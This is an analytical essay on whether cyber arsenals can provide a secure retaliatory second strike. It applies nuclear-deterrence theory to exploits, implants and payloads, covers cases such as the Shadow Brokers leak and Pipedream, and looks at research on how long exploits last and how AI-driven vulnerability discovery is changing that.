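# Can Cyber Weapons Provide a Secure Second Strike?

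## What is a secure second strike, and what is a cyber weapon made of?

A secure second strike is the assured ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing an enemy's first attack. The idea comes from the nuclear strategy of the late 1950s, when some American analysts feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the bombers meant to retaliate. States now also have cyber weapons, which consist of code and footholds in foreign networks that can be used to disrupt an opponent's computers and the machinery they control. Some officials want these weapons to deter as well. *Deterrence Stability in the Cyber Age* (Geist, 2015) recounts how Admiral Michael Rogers, the head of US Cyber Command, told a Senate committee in March 2015 that the United States should consider enlarging its offensive capacity "to get to that point of deterrence". A cyber arsenal could deter as a nuclear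 one does only if enough of it would still work after an enemy's first attack.

### Why a retaliatory force has to survive

A state can try to prevent an attack by ensuring it would fail (deterrence by denial) or by threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards (deterrence by punishment). Nuclear weapons left little room for denial. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter wrote that he knew of no reliable way to spare American cities enormous damage in a surprise thermonuclear attack. Geist thinks denial is far more practical in cyberspace, where a defender can keep changing the systems that an attacker has to get into. A state whose cyber retaliation proved unreliable would therefore still have denial to fall back on, which the nuclear powers largely did not.

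The threat of punishment is vulnerable because an attacker can target the weapons that would carry it out. Attacks on an enemy's weapons are called counterforce, and attacks on things it values, such as cities and industry, are called countervalue. A rational aggressor opens with counterforce to avoid a countervalue reply. Deterrence therefore depends on the weapons that would survive. The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate, heavily sheltered points, the chance of one surviving was about one in a million. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point with less extreme figures in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling (1980) in its later edition), writing that 200 bombers that are safe against attack may be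 worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival.

Having more weapons can make a second strike more secure. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the enemy has to fire just over 200. Against 400 it needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. In general, the attacker needs about N × log₂(N/100) shots against N missiles, so the number of shots grows faster than the number of missiles. Schelling's arithmetic assumes that each shot destroys at most one weapon. Cyber weapons can violate that assumption because a single software fix may disable every weapon that relies on the same flaw.

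Vulnerable forces also make war more likely when neither side wants one. Schelling describes a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly, yet each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling formalized this as a game between two countries in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, first circulated in 1958. If neither attacks, each gets 1; if both attack, each gets 0. A country that attacks alone gets h and its victim gets −h, so h measures the advantage of surprise. Each country also has some known probability P of attacking when it should not, through error, irrationality or a misjudgment of what it wants.

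For a country facing such an opponent, waiting is worth (1 − P) − Ph and attacking is worth (1 − P)h. Waiting is better as long as P < 1 − h. In Schelling's example h is 0.5, so waiting is better as long as the probability that the other side will attack without good reason is below 0.5. If h is 0.9, a probability above 0.1 leads both sides to attack. Forces that can survive a surprise attack lower h and so raise the risk each side can tolerate without attacking.

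If both players are calculating, either P is over the limit for one of them and both attack, or both hold off. Alarm does not build gradually between them as it does in the burglar story. That spiral appears only when Schelling assumes that the players act on nerves instead of calculation, so that each becomes more likely to shoot as the other looks more frightened. In practice, secure forces help in both cases, because a government that knows its weapons will survive has time to check whether an alarm is real, and an opponent who knows this has less reason to panic. Schelling (1960) made this argument about accidents and false alarms in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*.

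### Wohlstetter's six requirements

Survival alone does not produce retaliation. Wohlstetter listed six obstacles between an ordinary day in peacetime and a completed retaliatory strike:

1. The force must be affordable and stable in peacetime operation, with a tolerable risk of accidents and false alarms.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its government must be able to decide to retaliate and to communicate the decision.
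4. The weapons must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission.
5. They must penetrate active defences, such as fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
6. They must destroy the target in spite of passive defences, such as shelters, dispersal and evacuation.

"A system must get over all six," he wrote, and a sensible enemy would concentrate on whichever obstacle the system was least able to overcome. Money spent on one obstacle is unavailable for the others. Spreading bombers over more bases, for instance, helps them survive, but a squadron that costs half a billion dollars over five years might still be destroyed by one missile costing sixteen million.

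The missile submarine, which strategists usually treat as the model of a secure force, shows how demanding the list is. Wohlstetter assessed the American Polaris submarine before it entered service. It did well on survival because it moved and hid. Its missiles could reach the Soviet Union without the tankers and foreign bases that most American bombers needed, although tenders stationed overseas would let the navy keep more boats at sea. Communication was a severe problem because an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the headquarters that sent them. The missiles were small, which suited a submarine but left less room for decoys to help them get past defences.

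The submarine missiles' low accuracy and small payload also mattered, but only against some targets. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons with an average error of two miles would kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. Strong shelters would raise the number of weapons needed to about 60, and deep rock shelters to over a thousand. A submarine force could thus meet the listed requirements if its owner built communications that survived the first strike, bought enough missiles to get through, and aimed them at large, poorly sheltered cities. Schelling thought such submarines reassured both sides, because a force that cannot be found can still retaliate after an attack and so does not need to strike first.

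Wohlstetter's list has held up better than his pessimism about the overall balance. The Defense Post (2024) argues that the superpower balance was robust throughout the Cold War, but credits him with alerting other strategists to the operational requirements of deterrence. Both judgments can be right, since the balance may have held partly because planners worked on the weaknesses he described.

### The parts of a cyber weapon

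Unlike a warhead, which carries its own destructive energy, a cyber weapon depends for its effect on the system it enters. In the RAND monograph *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, Libicki (2009) stresses that attackers in cyberspace succeed by exploiting the enemy's vulnerabilities, without generating any force of their own. He defines a cyberattack as one state's deliberate disruption or corruption of a system of interest to another state, which excludes spying.

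Suppose one state wants to be able to black out a city in another, and targets the power company that serves it. The company's engineers log in from home through a gateway, and the gateway's software mishandles one kind of malformed request. This flaw is the vulnerability, and it is a zero-day as long as the manufacturer does not know about it. The attackers write a program, the exploit, that sends such a request to take control of the gateway. Once in, they spend some weeks working their way from the office network to the control room, and leave a hidden program, an implant, that lets them return. Their working foothold in the network is their access. They then prepare code that will open the circuit breakers at forty substations and wipe the operators' computers. This code is the payload, the only part that does the damage the attackers want.

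Each part can fail while the others remain sound:

- **Vulnerability.** The manufacturer finds the flaw and issues a patch. The attackers can no longer break in that way, but the patch does not remove an implant that is already in the control room.
- **Exploit.** An update rearranges the gateway's software without fixing the flaw. The exploit now crashes the gateway, and the attackers have to rewrite it.
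- **Access.** The company's security staff find the implant, or a technician replaces the computer it sat on without ever noticing it. The attackers can use the exploit again if the flaw is still open, though they may need weeks to get back to the control room.
- **Payload.** The company buys breaker controllers from another manufacturer. The implant still answers, but the commands it sends no longer open anything.

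The attackers can therefore keep the implant in place, which requires the access and the payload to last, or hold the exploit in reserve and break in when the time comes, which requires the vulnerability, the exploit and the payload to last. If each part had an 80 per cent chance of lasting a year, independently of the others, the implant alone would give them a 64 per cent chance of a usable weapon and the reserve exploit alone about 51 per cent. Keeping both would give about 74 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the last is probably too high, because an investigator who finds the implant may trace it back to the vulnerability.

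The enemy can disable the power-company weapon through routine maintenance, without knowing the weapon exists. A submarine's owner faces nothing quite like this risk. Geist notes that a timely patch can make a well-designed attack ineffective.

Keeping the implant in place has another drawback. Libicki points out that a defender may be unable to tell whether an implant is meant to steal information or cause disruption. If the company's staff find it during a crisis, their government may conclude that an attack is about to begin, which would put it in much the same position as Schelling's householder.

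The power company also shows why it is hard to separate counterforce from countervalue targets in cyberspace, since the same substations may supply homes, hospitals and an air-defence headquarters. Geist attributes this difficulty to the loose connection between networks and geography, which also makes the damage hard to confine. Libicki goes further, arguing that cyberwar "can only be countervalue" because it cannot disarm the people who wage it. If he is right, cyber weapons give their owner no incentive to strike first, because they cannot damage the other side's striking force. Schelling valued the same property in the submarine.

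### Two meanings of "second strike"

In nuclear strategy, a second strike is the victim's retaliation. Some writers on cyber conflict use the phrase for an attacker's follow-on strike, which it can still deliver after using its first set of weapons. The two meanings are easy to confuse in a work such as Libicki's, where the section "Preserving a Second-Strike Capability" appears in a chapter about ongoing cyberwars in which both sides are trading attacks.

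The ambiguity arises because a retaliator may well have to strike more than once, so it too needs weapons left for the next round. Using an exploit shows the victim what to fix, so the exploit may not work again, and Libicki doubts that any feasible cyber retaliation could eliminate or disarm the offending state. Here "second strike" always means retaliation by the side that was attacked first, and "reserve" means the stock of exploits, accesses and payloads that it has held back to retaliate with.

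### The six requirements in cyber terms

Wohlstetter's list carries over to such a reserve with some adjustment:

| Nuclear requirement | Question for a cyber reserve |
|---|---|
| Affordable, stable peacetime operation | What does it cost to keep exploits and accesses usable while they sit idle, and how much alarm does their discovery cause? |
| Survival | Can an enemy's first strike destroy the reserve, and how much of it decays with no strike at all? |
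| Decision and communication | Can the victim identify the attacker in time, and can its orders still reach the implants? |
| Reaching the target | Is there still a way into the target network on the day? |
| Penetrating active defences | Will the weapon get past patches and monitoring, especially once a threat has put the defender on guard? |
| Damage despite passive defences | Do backups, spare equipment and manual operation keep the harm below what the enemy would accept? |

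The entry on decision matters much more for cyber weapons than for the nuclear weapons Wohlstetter studied. He could largely assume that a country would know it had suffered a nuclear attack and who was responsible. Libicki, by contrast, argues that a would-be attacker has to take retaliation into account only if the victim is likely to detect the attack, identify the attacker confidently enough to act, judge that the attack crossed some threshold, strike back, and cause real pain. The first three must happen before the victim uses any of its reserve.

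Deterrence also requires the enemy to know that the reserve exists, which Wohlstetter does not list separately among his six conditions. At the 2015 hearing, Senator Angus King repeated a point from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, that a doomsday machine serves no purpose unless its builder tells people about it. The owner of the power-company weapon can reveal only so much, because naming the gateway and the flaw would prove the threat but would also lead the company to install a patch.

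## Can a first strike destroy a cyber arsenal?

An aggressor who wants to avoid cyber retaliation could try to destroy the victim's arsenal in the opening attack. Libicki argued in 2009 that no such attack could work, and that a state would gain nothing by trying. His argument holds up well for hackers and their computers, but less well for the secrets they depend on.

Libicki's RAND monograph approaches the question from the retaliator's side. If hitting back does not persuade an attacker to stop, might it at least take away the attacker's ability to continue? The same reasoning applies to a first strike, because the aggressor would be trying to destroy the same kind of capability. It runs as follows:

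1. A cyberattack requires talented hackers, intelligence on the target, exploits that match the target's vulnerabilities, a computer and a network connection.
2. Almost any computer and any connection will do. An attacker whose machine is destroyed loses a few hundred dollars.
3. Some attacks need powerful hardware to break codes or take software apart for study. That hardware can stay offline, where a cyberattack can hardly reach it.
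4. Other attacks use botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Attackers can rent these, and Libicki thinks a cyberattack could barely dent one.
5. Even a physical attack might not destroy a state's capability, unless its hackers cluster in one place.

Libicki concludes that use is more likely than an enemy's attack to weaken a state's cyber capability. The victim learns from each use what to fix, so the attacker must find another flaw, which takes more effort and may yield a weaker weapon. Spying uses up exploits more slowly because victims often don't notice it for a long time.

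If Libicki is right, cyber weapons add nothing to h, the advantage of surprise in Schelling's game. The victim of an attack can also take its time to retaliate, because there is no enemy weapon it could destroy before the next attack.

Libicki is equally sceptical of automatic counterattacks on the attacking computer. An attacker that expects one can make its attack appear to come from an orphanage, a trusted ally or a machine inside the victim's own network. It can also place a decoy in front of its real computer to record the counterattack and study the victim's methods.

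The argument is convincing for computers and connections, which are cheap to replace. Hackers, intelligence and exploits take much longer to assemble. Libicki acknowledges that a state could lose its hackers if they all worked in one building. He does not consider that an enemy might steal or publish the exploits, or clear intruders out of its own networks before attacking.

### Bombing the hackers

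Israel has attempted something close to Libicki's exception. In May 2019, during an exchange of fire with Hamas, the Israeli military bombed a building in Gaza where it said Hamas's cyber operatives worked. It said it had already stopped the cyberattack they were attempting. The strike showed that a strong air force can hit a small group of hackers in a known location, but not that bombing them would stop an attack in progress or keep survivors from resuming work elsewhere.

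A large state's hackers are harder to reach. The US National Security Agency (NSA) broke into foreign networks to gather intelligence through a unit called Tailored Access Operations. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, this unit had an office park in Maryland and further teams in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Texas. An aggressor would have to bomb five American states to reach them all. That would start a shooting war with a nuclear power, which an aggressor hoping to keep the conflict in cyberspace would want to avoid.

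### Stealing the tools

The NSA's arsenal nevertheless suffered heavy losses without a first strike. On 13 August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an online auction of hacking tools stolen from the agency and posted a free sample. According to the researcher Gianpaolo Russo, the group published screenshots in January 2017 of what it claimed was a 2013 NSA kit for breaking into Windows computers. *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, dates the group's release of a large set of Windows tools to 14 April 2017.

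The best-known tool was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA had used it for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, and one former employee compared the intelligence haul to "fishing with dynamite". Long use had not exhausted it, which fits Libicki's remark that spying depletes exploits slowly. Theft ended its value as a secret weapon, a possibility that his comparison between use and attack leaves out.

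After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the tools became public. The warning helped disable the agency's own weapon, but NSA employees had long feared that an enemy who acquired EternalBlue could use it against the Defense Department. A navy that lost a missile to thieves could keep the rest of its stock in service, but the NSA could not protect American computers from EternalBlue without also protecting every foreign target that installed the update.

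Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) gives the condition of twelve of the leaked exploits at the time of the April release:

| Condition in April 2017 | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Fixed in March 2017 | EternalBlue, EternalChampion, EternalRomance, EternalSynergy |
| Fixed by updates issued between 2008 and 2014 | EclipsedWing, EducatedScholar, EmeraldThread, EskimoRoll |
| Fixed before the release of Windows Vista | ErraticGopher |
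| Not fixed, but did not work on products that Microsoft still supported | EnglishmanDentist, EsteemAudit, ExplodingCan |

At the start of 2017, only four of the twelve could still have worked against a supported and fully updated system. The other eight had stopped working on such systems because of their age, not the leak, as none of the leaked files dated from later than 2013. The remaining four looked separate in an inventory but had a common weakness, since a single security bulletin covered them all, which TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft patches most NSA Windows exploits* identifies as MS17-010.

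An exploit still works on computers that have not installed the published fix. On 12 May 2017, two months after the patch, criminals used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted data on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. A retaliator whose exploits had just become public could likewise still find machines to attack, but it would have much less choice of target, because an aggressor planning ahead would update its power stations and ministries first.

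The Shadow Brokers' leaks damaged more than the NSA's Windows exploits. Fifteen months after the first release, the NSA was still replacing much of its arsenal and was starting fewer operations because it had to rebuild its tools, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Some agency veterans saw decade-old projects shut down because the Shadow Brokers had published the implants those projects relied on. "Every time it happens, you essentially have to start over," said Leon Panetta, a former CIA director.

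The theft also led to the agency losing some of its staff, without any physical attack. Investigators did not know whether outside hackers, an insider or both had taken the files, so they treated anyone with access to the code as a possible culprit. They questioned and suspended employees, and experienced specialists left for better-paid jobs. Much of this account comes from former officials, and an NSA spokesman denied that morale had suffered. Even according to the former officials, the agency lost a large part of its arsenal but kept working.

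How much of an arsenal one theft can remove depends on how its owner builds and stores the weapons. Suppose a state has 100 cyber weapons, needs 40 of them to retaliate, and each has an even chance of staying secret. If the weapons leak independently of one another, the chance that at least 40 stay secret is about 98 per cent. Suppose instead that the state builds them from five toolkits, with 20 weapons to each, and that each toolkit has an even chance of leaking. The chance that at least two toolkits stay secret, leaving the state enough weapons to retaliate, is about 81 per cent. If the state keeps all five toolkits in one vault, so that a thief gets everything or nothing, the chance falls to 50 per cent.

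The third arrangement is plausible, though the numbers are invented. The Shadow Brokers had obtained entire toolkits intact, which led investigators to suspect that someone had walked out with a thumb drive. Harold Martin, a contractor arrested in 2016, had allegedly taken nearly all of one NSA hacking operation's tools. In Schelling's missile arithmetic, a country could make its force more secure by buying more weapons, but a cyber power gains more from keeping its tools technically different and in separate hands than from adding to their number.

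### Exposing a weapon before its first use

The leaked Windows exploits relied on flaws that Microsoft could fix. Pipedream, a toolkit for attacking the computers that run industrial machinery, posed a different problem. The security firm Dragos analysed it with several partners in early 2022 and reported with high confidence, in *CHERNOVITE’s PIPEDREAM Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, that nobody had yet used it for destructive effect. Dragos also judged that a state had built it for future operations against equipment used in liquefied natural gas and electric power, and said it was rare to be able to study such a weapon before its deployment.

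American agencies disclosed the toolkit on 13 April 2022 in CISA's *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices*, warning that it could find and take control of certain Schneider Electric and Omron industrial controllers, as well as servers using OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging industrial data. The toolkit had lost its secrecy even though it had not been used and no one had attacked its makers.

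Pipedream may have remained effective. Robert Lee, head of Dragos, explained in ASIS International's *No Longer a PIPEDREAM SEVENTH ICS Focused Malware Discovered* that it did not depend on flaws specific to the Schneider and Omron products. It used functions that the equipment needs for ordinary work, which also made it harder to detect. The OPC Foundation's *CISA Alert (AA22-103A)* (2022) disputed the official claim that the tools compromised OPC UA servers. The foundation, which maintains the standard, said the tools used OPC UA as intended, with passwords the attackers had obtained elsewhere.

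No single update could therefore block Pipedream the way MS17-010 blocked EternalBlue. Plant operators had to watch for suspicious commands and check their security settings. The foundation said these settings would greatly reduce the risk if configured correctly. Each operator has to do this work separately, and some will neglect it, so exposure probably weakened Pipedream least against them. Dragos also thought that the developers could easily adapt the toolkit to a wider range of targets.

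Weapons that misuse ordinary functions are harder to stop by patching than weapons that exploit flaws, but they still need a way into the plant and, for OPC UA servers at least, working passwords. A retaliator that favours them therefore relies more heavily on access, which the enemy can remove in other ways.

### Clearing out the footholds

A retaliator's implants sit on computers that belong to the aggressor or its citizens, as if a navy had to keep its missile submarines in enemy harbours. The aggressor does not have to attack anything abroad to remove the implants. Before striking, it can search its networks, reinstall suspect machines, change passwords and disconnect its most important systems. Even in peacetime, American agencies have been searching in this way for intrusions they attribute to the Chinese group Volt Typhoon.

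The NSA lost footholds to such a search in 2015. The Russian security firm Kaspersky Lab had been looking for the agency's implants, guided partly by code names in files that former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, NSA hackers hurried to replace implants in many countries with new ones that they hoped Kaspersky could not detect. In February 2015 Kaspersky published its findings and updated its antivirus software, which then removed implants that the NSA had not replaced. The agency temporarily lost a considerable flow of intelligence.

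An ordinary product update had therefore removed footholds in several countries at once. The NSA limited the loss only because it had some warning, which an aggressor preparing a surprise attack would try not to give. The episode also shows that an agency can regain access over time. That is enough for spying, but a retaliator may need its footholds in the days after an attack.

Removing implants quietly would be worse for deterrence than exposing them publicly. Libicki warns that a defender may find an exploit and respond in ways the attacker cannot detect. The defender could even program around the vulnerability so that its system appears to fail when it has not. Geist recommends that the United States build large numbers of decoy systems, convincing enough that intruders believe they have reached a real target. A retaliator facing such decoys could have dozens of responsive implants, with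 few of them on real targets. An implant on a decoy may keep responding normally, so the retaliator may not get the warning a navy gets when a submarine fails to report.

An attacker can also weaken the exploits its victim holds in reserve by fixing flaws in its own systems before it strikes. Libicki observes that an attacker knows which flaws it has used and may have fixed them in its own systems. If the victim had found one of the same flaws and saved it for retaliation, its exploit would then fail against the attacker.

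These preparations would be hard to complete across a whole country. Libicki notes that private firms own almost all American energy, communications and financial infrastructure, and that the government has no privileged knowledge of its vulnerabilities. Any government whose infrastructure is also mostly privately owned would have to tell many companies what to look for, and the more companies it told, the more likely the retaliator would be to find out. A secret purge is most plausible for a limited number of important systems, which are also the ones the retaliator most wants to threaten.

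### Counting what would survive

Nuclear planners could at least estimate how much of a force would survive a first strike. According to Geist, they got rough counts of enemy bombers and missiles from satellite photographs. They could calculate a missile's chance of destroying a target from the missile's accuracy and the target's hardness, at first with slide rules. They then used larger models of a nuclear exchange to estimate how many weapons the victim would have left. Analysts argued over the inputs, but most of the disputed values were within a factor of ten.

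Geist doubts that anyone could build a model of cyber attacks reliable enough to judge whether deterrence is stable. Cyber weapons can appear or become useless overnight, whereas a new type of missile took years to develop and enter service. Their effects also spread through connections between machines instead of over a measurable area. To model an attack, an analyst would have to map which systems depend on which and track each system's state from moment to moment, since the same machine may react differently depending on what it is doing. A well-placed attack might bring down everything that relies on one machine, but those dependencies are hard to learn in advance, and small errors about them could completely change the model's results.

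Collecting the information would itself be dangerous. An American model would require a comprehensive assessment of the country's own vulnerabilities, and Geist expects enormous damage if an enemy obtained even a fraction of that assessment. The Shadow Brokers leak, which began the year after his article appeared, makes that worry look reasonable.

Libicki claims that a state's cyber capability would survive an attack, while Geist doubts whether anyone could predict what it would still be able to do. These views do not directly contradict each other, because Geist does not discuss whether an enemy could disarm a state's hackers. A state could keep all its hackers and still not know which of their weapons would work. Geist concludes that policymakers could never count on a cyber version of assured destruction, which is a serious problem for a force meant to make retaliation certain.

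Uncertainty also restrains the aggressor. Geist argues that only a desperate or foolhardy opponent would attempt a crippling cyberattack without reliable intelligence about its likely effects. If both sides are equally ignorant, an aggressor that has disabled 80 per cent of an arsenal may still hold back because it cannot tell whether it has disabled 80 per cent or 20.

Espionage can make that ignorance very unequal. A state that had secretly copied its opponent's toolkits would know which flaws to fix at home and which implants to look for, while the owner would still trust weapons that its enemy was ready to defeat. Libicki's claim that preemption is pointless would no longer hold, because the spying state could suddenly purge its networks as it struck first, and would have a reason to act before the owner replaced the stolen tools. An owner who suspected the theft would feel similar pressure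 to use its weapons before they became worthless.

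## How long does an unused cyber weapon last?

Cyber weapons can stop working even if nobody steals, attacks or uses them. In *A Matter of Time* (2018), the political scientist Max Smeets calls them transitory, meaning they can do harm only for a limited time. He argues that this makes them different from other weapons in kind as well as in degree. The newest American nuclear weapons were about 25 years old at the time. By contrast, in the best available study of exploits, a quarter lasted less than 18 months and three-quarters lasted less than ten years.

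### How a cyber weapon ages

After someone writes an exploit for a flaw, the maker of the software may also find the flaw, release a patch and announce it. Some owners of affected machines install the patch within hours, and others never do. The order of these events varies, and attackers may strike before the maker knows about the flaw or only after the announcement. An exploit held in reserve is most useful before the maker finds the flaw. Once the patch is out, the exploit stops working on each machine as its owner installs the patch.

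Smeets likens an unused cyber weapon to a financial option that its holder can exercise at any time. The weapon's value changes unpredictably, and falls sharply if someone else uses the same weapon.

He also develops six propositions about why some cyber weapons last longer than others. They concern the type of vulnerability, access and payload, and the characteristics of the attacker and the defender. At the power company described earlier, these factors might work out as follows:

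| Factor | Likely to last longer | Likely to fail sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A flaw built into a chip, which remains until the company replaces the machine | A flaw in software that updates itself |
| Access | Several implants on equipment that the company rarely touches | One implant on an engineer's laptop |
| Payload | Commands that many models of breaker controller accept | Code written for a single model |
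| Attacker | An agency that saves its exploits for a few important targets | A criminal group that uses them on thousands of machines |
| Defender | A company with few security staff and slow maintenance | A company that searches for intruders and patches quickly |

Smeets concludes that the short life of cyber weapons benefits great powers and requires a different way of funding military programmes. Because the weapons keep expiring, a state needs permanent staff to replace them. A smaller state might build a retaliatory force but be unable to maintain it.

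The owner also has to find out which weapons have expired. It can test an exploit on its own copy of the target's software. Checking an access requires contacting the implant, which gives the defender another chance to notice the traffic. Checking a payload requires recent information from inside the target, such as which controllers the company now uses. A state that has confirmed its exploit works can therefore still be wrong to think it has a usable weapon.

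An implant like the one at the power company can also remain in place after the flaw used to install it is patched. In September 2026, Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant urged customers to look for intruders before patching two flaws in Citrix's NetScaler networking products that attackers were already exploiting. He warned that the patch alone might not remove the intruders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

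Researchers have measured the lifetimes of vulnerabilities and exploits much more closely than those of implants or payloads. These measurements matter most to a retaliator that plans to break in only after it has been attacked.

### Lifetimes before AI bug-finding

The fullest evidence comes from Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study of 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. They belonged to a private research group that RAND calls BUSBY, and Ablon's conference slides on the study describe the group as a proxy for a nation-state. By March 2016 the exploits had met a variety of fates:

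| Condition of the underlying vulnerability | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Publicly unknown, in a product that the maker still maintained | 66 |
| Publicly unknown, in a product that the maker no longer updated | 13 |
| Found by others and announced as a security flaw, usually with a patch | 69 |
| Mentioned publicly by others, without a security announcement | 6 |
| Disclosed by BUSBY itself | 8 |
| Removed when the maker revised the code for other reasons | 21 |
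| Uncertain | 24 |

The 21 exploits lost to code revisions show how often routine maintenance can disable a weapon by accident, though they still worked on older versions of the software. Revisions can also help an attacker. BUSBY knew of one flaw that it could not exploit in the 32-bit version of a system, but the flaw became exploitable in the 64-bit version and then lasted more than five years. The 13 flaws in abandoned products would never be patched, which could make them valuable against targets that rarely replace their equipment.

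Many of the exploits were still alive when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart could not simply average the ages at death. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial. It estimates the chance of surviving to each age from all the cases observed up to that age. They estimated that an exploit lives 6.9 years (2,521 days) on average after the initial discovery of its vulnerability. A quarter died within 1.51 years, and another quarter lived beyond 9.5 years.

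The report also states that any given exploit is likely to last between 5.39 and 8.84 years. This range makes more sense as the margin of error around the average lifespan. It cannot describe individual exploits, since half of them last less than 1.51 years or more than 9.5.

Early losses matter more to a retaliator than the average lifespan. A state with 100 such exploits in reserve could expect to lose about 25 of them in the first 18 months, without knowing in advance which ones. Ablon and Bogart compared types of vulnerability, platforms, open and closed source code, and classes of exploit, and found nothing that reliably predicted a long life. They caution that too few exploits had died for small differences to show. Smeets may well be right that the type of vulnerability matters, but this dataset would not have helped an owner choose durable exploits.

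The study's estimate of rediscovery looks more reassuring than its estimates of exploit lifetimes. At the end of each year, the researchers counted how many of BUSBY's exploits relied on a flaw that others had found and disclosed. They discarded those and added new ones until the next check. The median loss was 5.76 per cent with yearly checks, 0.87 per cent with checks every 90 days, and 40 per cent when the full 14 years were treated as one interval.

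For planning, a safer estimate of an exploit's yearly chance of being lost is about 17 per cent, the rate implied by the loss of a quarter of exploits in 1.51 years. The median yearly loss of 5.76 per cent is too low to use for this. At that steady rate, exploits would last about 17 years on average, well over double the 6.9 years that the same study reports. One reason for the gap is that each yearly check included exploits found late in the year, which had been at risk for only weeks. The median also hides bad years, and the standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points was larger than the median.

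Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published a higher estimate in 2017, that 15 to 20 per cent of vulnerabilities are rediscovered within a year. They drew on bug records for widely used software such as browsers and Android, where many researchers search the same code and report what they find. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers and public researchers look for different flaws and use different methods. Automated testing, for instance, often finds different flaws than reading the code does. If Ablon and Bogart are right, the two estimates are compatible, and the lower one better reflects the rediscovery rate for a government stockpile at that time.

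Even the lower estimate probably understates the danger from another state. Ablon notes that the study compared one private collection with public knowledge, though comparing several private collections would have been ideal. An enemy intelligence service that found the same flaw could fix its own systems without disclosing it, and BUSBY's records would still have listed the exploit as alive.

Exploits that a state buys may not last as long as those it makes itself. The exploits BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, although they made up only 4 per cent of the collection. One research team told RAND that brokers had resold its exploits to several customers, and each additional customer makes exposure more likely. A typical lease on an exploit ran for about two years.

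A later RAND study by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, tried to estimate how long vulnerabilities last for a military programme. It used public records of 233 vulnerabilities up to August 2022 and measured the time from the last major software release before a flaw's discovery to the release of its patch. The longest averages were 1,115 days for business infrastructure such as mail servers, and 1,078 days for equipment such as home routers.

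These averages of about three years do not show that exploits had become shorter-lived since the BUSBY study. Tierney and colleagues could include only flaws that somebody had found and patched, while Ablon and Bogart also allowed for undiscovered ones. The starting date is also a rough guess, because the records seldom show when a flaw entered the software.

The Marine Corps study is more useful on how often targets change. Makers issued minor updates every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. A phone exploit would face about 18 updates a year, and an exploit for a power station's controllers would face about two. Any of those updates might break the exploit or the payload. By this measure, it is easiest to keep a weapon ready for industrial control systems, which are also the targets a retaliator would most like to threaten.

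### AI searches the same code

All these figures predate AI that can find serious flaws in large numbers. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of cURL, a data-transfer tool used in cars and medical devices, told KIOS for *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) that the models became noticeably better in early 2026. That April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found high-severity vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure important software.

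Restricting one model does not keep the ability scarce. Schneier (2026) points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already on general release, comparable to Mythos. A company called Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that Project Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. It gives no count of how many were patched, so the total does not show how many stockpiled exploits the project has disabled. The editorial reports that a Microsoft tool tested on Linux took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw. At that price, defenders can afford to check old and obscure code that nobody would have paid a person to read.

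Public records show a smaller but still rapid increase. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, or about one in 431.

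Those numbers imply roughly 61,000 public disclosures from January to August, less than half the number that Glasswing found in four months. Many of Glasswing's discoveries must therefore be missing from the public record. Some may be awaiting a patch, and others may be in private software with no public listing. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) notes that cloud providers often fix flaws found by AI without requesting an entry in the public catalogue. A government that watched only the catalogue could fail to notice that one of its exploits no longer worked.

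The kind of flaw matters as much as the number. Half of the vulnerabilities that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at infrastructure and at the boundaries that protect sensitive privileges. A state building a retaliatory arsenal would search the same places, so the overlap between public discoveries and private stockpiles, which Ablon and Bogart found to be small, may be growing.

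### Will governments run out of exploits?

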